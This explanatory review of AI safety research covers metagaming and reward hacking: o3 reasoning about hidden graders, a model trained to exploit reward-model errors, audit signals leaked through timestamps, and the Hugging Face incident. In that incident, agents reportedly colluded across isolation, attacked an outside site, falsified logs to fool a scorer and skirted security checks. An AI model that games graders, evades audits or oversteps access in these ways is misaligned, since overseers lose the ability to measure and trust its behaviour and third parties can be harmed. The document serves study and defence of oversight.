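Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's model o3, a stage that came before any safety training and aimed only at capabilities. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI. An AI monitor read the model's written reasoning and marked the samples that contained metagaming.

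The study measures whether models suspect they are being graded and guess how they are being checked, but only when they write this down. It does not score the guesses for accuracy, so a model that is wrong about its grader still counts as metagaming.

Some of the guesses were specific. One task tested whether the model would falsely claim to have fixed a software problem that has no solution. A late version of the model found a way around the requirements, then considered whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and catch the workaround. In another task, it speculated that a language model might score how believable its answer was.

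Metagaming became more common both in alignment evaluations, which test for misbehaviour, and in the hard engineering tasks that OpenAI uses to measure capabilities. The monitor also counted a narrower kind of reasoning, in which the model recognised that it was in an alignment test. This rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment evaluations, although OpenAI had not trained the model on such tasks. It stayed at zero in the engineering tasks.

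In Log Falsification, where the model is under pressure to falsify records that exceed a required limit, metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. Incentives mattered more than length. In a quiz where the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, it reasoned more and more about evaluation as training went on, but this did not happen when a low score would block deployment. The model seems to have thought about evaluation mainly when doing the task well conflicted with some other outcome.

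Ordinary requests to fix bugs also produced a lot of metagaming, including guesses about what hidden tests would cover and how the grader worked. The researchers saw almost none in very simple Python exercises, in single questions about AI research, or in tasks where the user explicitly permitted an action that would otherwise look risky. Only one of about 100 versions of the permission tasks, a request for a realistic phishing email for a training course, led to long reasoning about grading. One of the researchers informally suggested that the model thinks about graders wherever doing so would have helped it during training. If that is right, metagaming will be most common in difficult tasks with a checkable result, which are also the tasks where developers most need layered grading.

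Despite all this reasoning, the observed rate of successful reward hacks stayed very low across all the training environments. This is evidence against the simplest worry, that a model which thinks about hidden tests will soon learn to get past them. It is not conclusive, because hacks that every check missed would not be counted. In many of the alignment evaluations, however, misbehaviour increased or stayed similarly high. In a survey about the model's wish for more power, for example, the model considered a growing range of ideas about what would earn reward, but misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. As training went on, the model also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there.

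The model's vocabulary made this reasoning hard to monitor. It increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever was overseeing it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety research organisation, for many things related to evaluation or deception, and wrote that word more often than "OpenAI". A filter for words like "grader" or "test" would have missed much of the metagaming, and the researchers found these uses only by reading many samples themselves.

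Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects, as a comparison of the late version with the released o3 shows.

| Task | Metagaming, late version | Metagaming, released o3 | Misbehaviour, late version | Misbehaviour, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

In the unsolvable coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the large fall in Log Falsification means that the model had come to behave well for better reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about grading. Written metagaming is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

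### Whether thinking about the grader is a fault

A detailed critique of the study starts from the study's definition of metagaming as reasoning about oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. A programmer fixing a bug will naturally ask which tests the fix must pass. Whether that question lies outside the story depends on what the task's author intended, and the model has only the text. Even reasoning about whether the author wants the model to think about grading involves some metagaming.

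One of the published transcripts illustrates the difficulty. The prompt showed the model a benchmark question and asked whether the text was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. The model tried at length to remember which dataset the question came from, a reasonable approach given that the prompt had asked about the text's purpose.

The critic also argues that models may behave differently in graded episodes. If training had taught them to pursue reward everywhere, they would constantly waste effort looking for answer keys in everyday work, and in the critic's experience they don't. Their bad habits in everyday use, such as stock phrases, look more like reflexes, because the habits continue even when a user explains that they are counterproductive. In informal trials, Claude models that had a numerical score to raise exploited its flaws. When the critic gave them the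 same criteria as guidance, without a score, their work was much closer to what the critic wanted.

One of the study's authors replied that the concept needs a tighter definition and that the transcript was meant to show how tangled such reasoning can become. Schoen and Nitishinskaya had already written that metagaming is not harmful in itself, and they found no sign of the openly malicious persona that some other training experiments have produced. The remaining disagreement is mostly about everyday use. The author who replied believes reward hacking is fairly common there and gives little weight to one person's experience.

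Under layered grading, the same guess about hidden tests can help a model write careful code or plan a hack.

 

A high rate of metagaming is therefore weak evidence of bad intent, but it shows that the model is looking for the information that layered grading is meant to hide. If models do pursue scores only in episodes that look graded, their good behaviour in everyday use is little evidence of how they behave in training.

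### Opposite beliefs about the grader

Researchers can give a model a belief about its grader and measure what the model does with it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented research papers, news articles and textbook passages that presented a claim about the grader as fact. Their experiment measures whether a model acts on such knowledge, not whether it could have discovered it.

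A single belief would not settle the matter. Suppose the documents state that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a loop in Python, and the model starts to use them. It may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have concluded that users like them, or the documents may simply have brought them to mind. Højmark and colleagues therefore set the grader against another authority. In one set of documents the grader prefers list comprehensions and the other authority prefers ordinary loops, and in a second set the preferences are reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set and calculated

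grader gap = (rate of list comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (rate when the other authority prefers them).

If the copies write list comprehensions 70% and 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the other authority and near zero for one that followed neither. The other authorities were the user, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European regulation.

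The researchers applied this test to several versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities that weren't graders, the gap stayed small and changed much less. Training had therefore made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

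The result on broken promises in the first section came from the same method. The gap between the two copies was 16 points for an early version and 78 for a late one. On a second honesty test, Log Falsification, the gap was also small for the early version and large for the late one.

To check that the gap measures what they intended, Højmark and colleagues tested models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards, and its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. A second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, showed a much smaller change, which matched Redwood's view that it had absorbed the hacking less deeply. The team also trained three models, one to flatter the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which authority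 each model favoured.

A simpler example involved no fine-tuning on documents. The researchers asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but stray metadata in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model answered 4. In further trials with similar tasks, the prompt also stated the probability of an audit. The model took some account of this, but it sometimes did what the grader rewarded even when an audit was almost certain. It also did so when the prompt warned that people would review its reasoning, and in some of these cases it had concluded that the warning was a bluff.

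These trials are consistent with the earlier evidence that announcing a review is an unreliable deterrent. They are weaker evidence about audits in training, which lower the reward whether or not the policy predicts them.

### A model taught its reward model's errors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model at Anthropic that learned about its graders' errors from documents. The team invented 52 errors and wrote paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that presented them as real flaws in reward models. One supposed flaw was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't belong in the dish.

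After training on the documents alone, the model exploited the errors about as often as Claude 3.5 Haiku, the ordinary model used for comparison. The team then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning against a simulated reward model that had those 47 errors. The examples did not include the other five, and the simulated reward model did not reward them, but the model still began to exploit them much more often.

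The model also exploited reward model errors that were first described to it in a prompt. The researchers gave it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models give higher scores to answers with code blocks, even unnecessary ones. They then asked about a different article, and the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block.

Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the model to behave this way and to hide its aim, to test whether other teams could discover it. The experiment therefore shows that a model can use knowledge from documents to exploit errors it was never rewarded for exploiting, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a model. Like the contrastive experiment, it tests whether a model acts on knowledge of flaws. It doesn't test whether the model can find them, because the documents already described them.

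For layered grading, the five errors that earned no reward matter most. They suggest that a policy may be able to exploit a rarely used judge without encountering it many times, if it has been given descriptions of that judge's weaknesses and training has rewarded it for exploiting other graders.

### How an audit can reveal itself too early

Zhu and colleagues study whether agents already in use can tell if a particular output will be audited, which is different from knowing how a developer grades in general. In their setting, an operator audits a random share of episodes to estimate how often the agent breaks a rule. The estimate is sound only if nothing the agent sees before it commits to an action depends on whether the episode was selected for audit.

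They prove how wrong the estimate can be. Let D measure how different audited and unaudited episodes look to the agent, from 0 if they look the same to 1 if the agent can always tell them apart. If the audit probability is p, the estimated violation rate can fall short of the true one by at most

(1 − p)D,

and an agent that makes the best use of what it sees reaches this limit. With 20% audits and D = 1, the error can be 80 percentage points. In a simulation with an invented agent that knew the draw, the agent attempted a violation in 79.2% of episodes and the audits found none. This is the extreme case of the cue calculation in the theory section.

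More audits do not solve the problem. They reduce the error, but they narrow the margin of uncertainty around the estimate faster, so the operator becomes confident in a wrong figure sooner. In one of the paper's examples, raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% made the stated upper limit unreliable after about 1,600 episodes instead of 4,900.

Zhu and colleagues then measured how much their own monitor revealed about which episodes it audited. The audits ran silently alongside the agent's work, and in 1,000 paired runs they never changed a decision or the recorded part of a response. But they added a delay, typically about 7 milliseconds, that showed up in timestamps the agent could read. From a single timing observation, a simple statistical classifier could tell audited from unaudited episodes almost perfectly. A less complete test on another system also suggested a leak, but the uncertainty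 interval included zero.

A language model may not use a signal even if a classifier can read it. The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini on office tasks in which a planted email contained instructions to leak information. When the email also included an instruction to skip the leak if an audit notice appeared, the leak succeeded in 67.6% of 136 vulnerable cases with the notice hidden and in 54.4% with it visible. Without that instruction, the notice had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. An instruction to react to a slow response also had no clear effect. The model therefore acted on an audit signal when told to, but there is no good evidence that it would look for one by itself.

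Even this limited response distorted the audits. Across all 560 cases, the leak succeeded 22.1% of the time without the notice and 14.6% with it. An operator who audited 20% of episodes and displayed the notice only in those would estimate a rate of 14.6%, when the true overall rate would be 20.6%. In a live run of 4,000 episodes, the upper limit calculated from the audits was 19.0%, but the actual rate was 20.5%. When the audited episodes showed no notice, the upper limit stayed above the actual rate throughout.

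The safest remedy is to draw the audit after the output is final, as the theory section recommended. In training, where the grader usually scores finished work, this is easy. It is harder when a check has to happen midway, for example because an agent needs approval before it acts, or because the developer may not store the data that the auditor needs. Zhu and colleagues suggest these measures for such cases:

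- make the response identical whether or not an audit is running
- make a new random draw for every action, so that signs of an earlier audit reveal nothing about the next
- show audit-like notices at random, independently of the real audits
- round timestamps, or release results only at fixed intervals.

Episodes that share computing resources can still leak information about which ones are being audited. If each agent can see the total load, and every audit adds the same amount to it, a high load makes it more likely that the agent's own episode is being audited. When 20% of episodes are audited, D is 0.8 for two episodes running together and still about 0.1 for a hundred. A training run may have far more episodes running at once, which would weaken the signal further. Isolating the auditor's hardware would remove it.

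### How real a staged test looks

Developers can also stage an opportunity to misbehave and record whether the model takes it. This works best if the model cannot tell the staged episode from real use. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how hard that is in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*. They call these staged tests audits, although the tests do not check a sample of ordinary outputs. They used Petri, a tool in which one model plays the user and invents the surrounding files and tools while another model does the task.

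An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, received one transcript of a staged test and one of real use, and had to say which was real. The "realism win rate" is how often it chose the staged one, so 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In five scenarios where a coding task had an impossible test, the judge chose the staged transcript only 4.6% of the time. When the researchers gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the figure rose to 32.8%.

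This measures whether a judge can recognise a test when it sees two complete transcripts. A policy in the middle of a task has a harder problem, because it sees only its own episode up to that point. If impressions of realism follow bell curves of equal width, the judge's success on pairs corresponds to about 88% accuracy on single transcripts before the tests were improved and 62% after. That would be only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, though a more capable model might do better than this judge.

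The more realistic tests did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked. An older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, hacked slightly more in them, but the estimates were too imprecise to establish a real difference. One explanation is that these models do not adjust their hacking to whether they are in a test. Kissane and colleagues mention another, that a model might change its behaviour only when it is nearly certain the situation is real, and even the improved tests may have left too much doubt.

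Realistic files helped little when the situation was implausible. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate was close to zero even with real resources. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the resources as well raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to mistake real conversations for tests if they contained harmful requests. Suspicion of being tested is therefore unreliable in unusual situations. This limits what a policy could gain from it, but a model may also treat a real emergency as a test.

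Kissane and colleagues compared the staged tests with only 25 to 30 real transcripts at a time, many of them from the first author's own work, and their results cover only a few models. Those models had also already finished training. A model trained on thousands of staged episodes, and penalised whenever it misbehaved in one, would have much more opportunity to learn what the episodes have in common.

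### Whether grading methods can stay secret

Research papers, model documentation and benchmark code describe hidden tests, AI judges and audits, and some of this material ends up in training data. The o3 transcripts suggest that models draw on it. o3 tried to recall the source of a benchmark question, and it used the name of a real safety organisation to refer to evaluations in general. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also quote METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which observed that GPT-5 sometimes recognised an evaluation but attributed it to the wrong organisation. A model can evidently know how people test models in general without having accurate knowledge of a particular grader.

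Reading about a grader also seems to have little effect on a model until training gives it a reason to use the information. In Marks and colleagues' experiment, the documents alone barely changed the model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found that late versions of o3 responded much more to documents about the grader than early versions, even though nobody had trained the late versions to exploit documented errors. So the risk of gaming probably grows with more reinforcement learning, even if the published descriptions of the grader stay the same.

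The size of the danger remains uncertain. In both experiments, the researchers trained models on many invented documents that repeated the same few claims. A few real papers in a very large training set would presumably affect a model less. None of these studies ran the direct test, which would be to give only one of two copies of a policy a description of the layered grading, train both copies under that grading, and compare how many hacks pass every layer.

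Some parts of a grading system are much easier to keep secret than others.

| What a policy might learn | Could a document reveal it? | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| That hidden tests, judges and audits exist | Yes | Assume that the policy knows |
| The audit rate | Yes, and rewards reflect it anyway | Choose a rate that deters even when known |
| A judge's weaknesses | Yes, for as long as the judge stays in use | Repair or replace the judge |
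| The inputs of hidden tests | Only if they leak | Write new tests regularly |
| Whether a given output will face an audit | No, if the draw comes after submission | Draw late, with fresh random numbers |

Zhu and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent knows the audit rule and its probabilities, and that only the random draw is secret. Cryptographers likewise design ciphers to stay secure when everything except the key is public. Random audits suit this approach well because a policy gains nothing from learning the audit rate if audits are frequent enough that gaming doesn't raise its expected reward. Keeping the rate secret helps little when audits are too rare, since a policy that keeps hacking will still learn that hacking raises its expected reward.

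Of the three defences, AI judges benefit least from secrecy. A judge's blind spots are stable, so researchers can describe them in papers and a model can learn them during training. Keeping the judge's identity secret offers limited protection, because exploits that work on one judge often work on others. A developer who relies on several judges therefore has more reason to replace them from time to time than one who relies mainly on random audits.

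Developers can also search their training data for descriptions of their graders and remove them. Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model and its training data succeeded by finding the small set of documents about reward-model errors. The researchers acknowledge that real descriptions would be more scattered and less explicit. Filtering also does not help if an agent can search the web while it works.

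A developer could instead try to change what the policy believes about its grader. In the experiment on broken promises, the late version of o3 was far more honest after reading that its grader rewarded honesty, which suggests that describing graders as strict might improve behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues warn that a model which is honest only because it expects a grader to reward honesty may stop being honest when the oversight changes. The description would also have to be true. If the policy read that the grader penalises hard-coded answers but training kept rewarding them, it would learn to disregard what it had read.

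## Reports from production training and incidents

Most of the training experiments described so far used small models and changed one or two checks at a time. Developers of much larger models use many checks at once, and some publish part of what they do. The Chinese company Xiaomi describes its checks in some detail in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models whose largest, Pro, has about a trillion parameters.

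### How Xiaomi graded MiMo-V2.6

About two-thirds of the reinforcement learning tasks involved programming. In many of them, the agent had to repair a bug in a public software project and earned a reward if its repair passed the tests. The project's maintainers had often already published a fix, and agents repeatedly looked it up instead of working out their own. Hidden tests cannot catch this, as explained earlier.

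Before reinforcement learning, Xiaomi collected cases of hacking from early experiments, had the model correct the faulty reasoning, and trained on the corrected versions. It then removed traces of the solutions from the training environments, restricted network access and told agents not to look for existing fixes. Such instructions are a weak safeguard by themselves. In tests by METR in 2025, which Rogero cites, a model hacked 80% of the time with the original prompt and 95% of the time when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended.

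Next, Xiaomi had a separate AI agent search the environments for ways to cheat. The agent found many that the researchers had not seen during training. The researchers fixed these and repeated the search until the agent could no longer find a working exploit in any environment. This is reassuring only to the extent that the agent searches as well as the policy, which makes about 25,000 attempts in every training step.

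During Xiaomi's training, when some of the 16 attempts at a programming problem passed the tests and others failed, an AI grader read all 16 together. It could also inspect the project's code and run further tests. If it confirmed that a solution depended on a leaked answer, it reset the reward to zero. Xiaomi also audited records of the agents' work offline and used what it found to repair the environments.

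Suppose a group contains four honest passes, four hacks and eight failures, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. Without the reset, the average is 0.5 and each hack scores 0.5 above it. With the reset, the average falls to 0.25. Each honest pass is then 0.75 above the average and each hack 0.25 below it, so the update discourages the hacks. But if the group contains no honest passes, every reward is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in giving caught hacks only the failure reward. Xiaomi's rule is therefore least effective on problems that the policy rarely solves honestly.

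For some of the easier programming tasks, Xiaomi multiplied the test result by two scores from an AI grader, one for the quality of the solution and one for how the agent went about it. A program that passes the tests and scores 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.4, while a program that fails the tests earns nothing. One very low score removes nearly all the reward, so this is much like requiring every layer to accept. However, the same grader gives both scores, so they may share blind spots.

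The judge and the model being trained may also share blind spots in Xiaomi's office tasks, where the judge was a version of MiMo-V2.6 itself, apparently from before reinforcement learning. Xiaomi checked whether different judge models agreed on each criterion. It recognised that agreement does not make a criterion right, so it also tested the criteria on answers constructed to look correct without solving the task.

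Grading took 12.7% of the computing cost of Pro's reinforcement learning, or about $330,000 out of $2.6 million.

### What a hack rate below 2% counts

Xiaomi states that confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout training for both Pro and the smaller Flash model. With 25,000 attempts per step, even a 1% rate would mean 250 hacks per step, so the behaviour did not disappear.

The figure covers only hacks that the grader confirmed. If the grader caught half of all hacks, the true rate could be close to 4%. The grader also skipped groups in which every attempt passed. It looked specifically for leaked or external answers, so it may not have counted other tricks, such as special cases written for the tests. When it failed to return a usable verdict, the attempt kept its original reward.

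It is also unclear which attempts the percentage covers. If it covers all attempts, but only programming tasks could produce a confirmed hack, an overall rate of 2% would mean nearly 3% among the programming tasks.

A low rate could mean that the policy rarely hacked or that it had learned which hacks the grader missed. The company that designed the grader also reported the result, and no outside group has published a check of it. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to use a different method to review a random sample of the attempts that the grader passed.

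### Training with one layer removed

The clearest way to measure what a layer contributes is to train a second model without it. Companies rarely publish such comparisons, probably in part because of the cost. Repeating Pro's reinforcement learning would cost another $2.6 million and might produce a worse model.

Xiaomi compared two shorter runs of Flash on programming tasks, one with the AI grader that read groups of attempts and one without it. With the grader, the pass rate on a separate benchmark kept improving through step 52. Without it, attempts grew much longer, more of them hit the length limit, and the improvement was hard to sustain. Xiaomi published pass rates and lengths for these runs, but not hack rates.

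Separate audits found that policies trained without the grader increasingly used workarounds such as suppressing errors, relaxing validation and changing settings specifically for the evaluation. This suggests that the grader discouraged code written merely to pass the tests. However, the audit findings came without counts. The grader also both cancelled the reward for hacks and shifted reward from poorly written solutions to better ones, and either effect could explain the difference.

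Rogero reproduces a similar comparison published by the Qwen team, which tracks a model's benchmark score during training with and without a tool that blocked known ways of cheating. Rogero takes it as some evidence that successful cheating during training strengthens the habit. But a benchmark score can rise because a model cheats more or because it programs better, so the score alone cannot show how much cheating the tool prevented. When the team blocked certain actions on the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried to get the same result with other commands.

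Anthropic researchers found that a model which learned to reward hack also became more likely to deceive people and disrupt monitoring. Additional training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. A developer who had checked only the conversations would have overestimated how well the training worked, which is a further reason to measure each layer separately.

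### Rates with different denominators

Rogero also collects hack rates from METR, Cursor and Transluce, which examined records of real coding sessions. The rates vary widely, partly because their denominators differ.

| Behaviour | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack (METR) | About 80% | Attempts at tasks in an early version of the benchmark MirrorCode |
| Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved a known solution (Cursor) | 63% | Successful solutions in 731 reviewed runs |
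| Severe cases of lying about success or weakening oversight (Transluce) | Nearly 2% | Recorded coding sessions |

It is misleading to compare one developer's cheating rate across all attempts with another's across successful attempts only. For example, if an agent makes 100 attempts, succeeds in 20 and cheats in ten, all of them successful, it has cheated in 10% of its attempts but 50% of its successes.

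Anthropic found 18 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key, succeeding twice. Rogero does not give the total number of runs, so these cases show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

The reported rate of gaming also depends on the detection method. On the coding tasks from the section on hidden tests, Anthropic's classifier flagged Claude Sonnet 4 nearly three times as often as hidden tests did. A company that switched from one method to the other could report a large rise or fall without any change in its model.

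METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. According to a secondhand summary, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, at least 16% of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating, and about 25 of 44 incidents that METR analysed involved deception. Deception could make up a large share of known incidents even if agents very rarely deceive anyone.

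The evidence is also mixed on whether more capable models hack more. Rogero notes that Cursor found they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench* also found that they generally do, except among Claude models, while *SpecBench* found that more capable models hack less. The three studies used different tasks and definitions, which could explain the disagreement as much as differences between the models.

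Despite these problems, the reports show that large models from several companies cheat on tests, and that some look for the hidden tests. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had used its intermediate submissions to expose a task's hidden test suite. Hidden tests can therefore fail even when the developer has not leaked them, if an agent can probe the system that runs them.

### Agents that tried to learn how they were scored

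The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is the largest documented case of agents investigating their own grader. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it for six days at OpenAI's offices and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They had about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

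The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which they had to use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a secret string. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass, and within hours they had worked out how to produce the secret strings without exploiting the programs.

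Submitting those strings would have earned full marks. But the instructions warned that an agent would fail if it used any other approach, and a published paper on the benchmark led the agents to expect that a model would check the record of their work. OpenAI had not implemented this check, but the agents believed it existed, so they were reluctant to rely on the strings alone. Many spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

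Wijk and colleagues conclude that this was also the main motive for attacking Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find information about the scorer. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. It labelled understanding the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail, and they consider the two motives hard to separate in many cases. The exact percentages are therefore less well supported than their conclusion about the group.

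Despite this effort, the agents learned little about the scorer, much as o3's metagaming showed a strong interest in the grader without accurate knowledge of it. One experiment revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but by July 13 the agents had found no general way to fool it. Many agents stopped abruptly on July 12, before they could submit their work, so it is unclear how they would have used what they knew.

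Communication between agents could still make it much easier for them to infer how a grader works. Suppose an experiment on the scorer lowers one agent's expected reward by 0.1 and raises that of each of 700 others by 0.001. An agent that cared only about its own score would not run the experiment, but the others would gain 0.7 in total, for a net group gain of 0.6. Some agents did give up their own chance of passing so that others could learn how the scoring worked. A developer who relies on each agent seeing only a small part of the grading process therefore has to keep the agents isolated from one another.

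Expecting to be disqualified also seems to have removed a reason for restraint. Many agents had seen their secret string early and assumed that the scorer would fail them for it. One such agent, asked to end its run early for the group's benefit, reasoned that its "own utility [was] maybe already near zero". Under the deterrence condition, such an agent could expect no reward for honest work and so had nothing to lose by cheating further. A grader that gave some credit for stopping and reporting the problem would have given these agents a reason to do so.

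### Hiding from the scorer and hiding from people

At least 20% of the agents in Wijk and colleagues' records expressed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions. About 7% falsified parts of it, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. Agents who explained in their reasoning why they wanted to alter a record always aimed to fool the automatic scorer. Agents rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and when they did, their reasoning was weak.

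Besides hiding from the scorer, the agents often reasoned about avoiding automatic security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A few also described harmful changes to Hugging Face's code as routine tests, which could have misled a human reader. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person to what was going on, but none did.

GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the reading for the investigation. Wijk and colleagues found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Both the model and the investigators could have missed subtle attempts to deceive people. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' account, but they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

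The result is only mildly encouraging for human spot checks, because these agents expected an automatic scorer and had little reason to prepare for a human reader. Agents that expected human review might put the same effort into misleading the reviewers.

### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

The agents made little effort to alter their written reasoning (chain of thought), although a scorer with the full record could have read their plans there. Wijk and colleagues suggest that, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' chain of thought, the agents may have learned that graders do not look at it. They may also have picked up this assumption from the benchmark's paper.

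If the first explanation is right, OpenAI's practice helped preserve the evidence the investigation relied on. It is an example of a developer keeping a check out of the reward so that the check remains useful as a measurement.

OpenAI disclosed that AI graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not make the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agrees with the company's analysis. Even so, the mistake shows that a developer's description of its grading may not match what happened in training. Outsiders could hardly have discovered the mismatch without OpenAI's disclosure.

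### Whether training taught the behaviour

The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, but OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. Rogero argues that OpenAI reinforced a cooperative search for exploits by continuing to train its models while they were successfully hacking an internal system. This is plausible, but only if attempts that used the messageboards scored better than those that didn't, and Rogero doesn't compare them. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

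METR proposes that future investigators establish whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. To see which layers of grading caught the misbehaviour and which rewarded it, investigators would need records of which checks ran on each output, what each check concluded and what final reward the output received.
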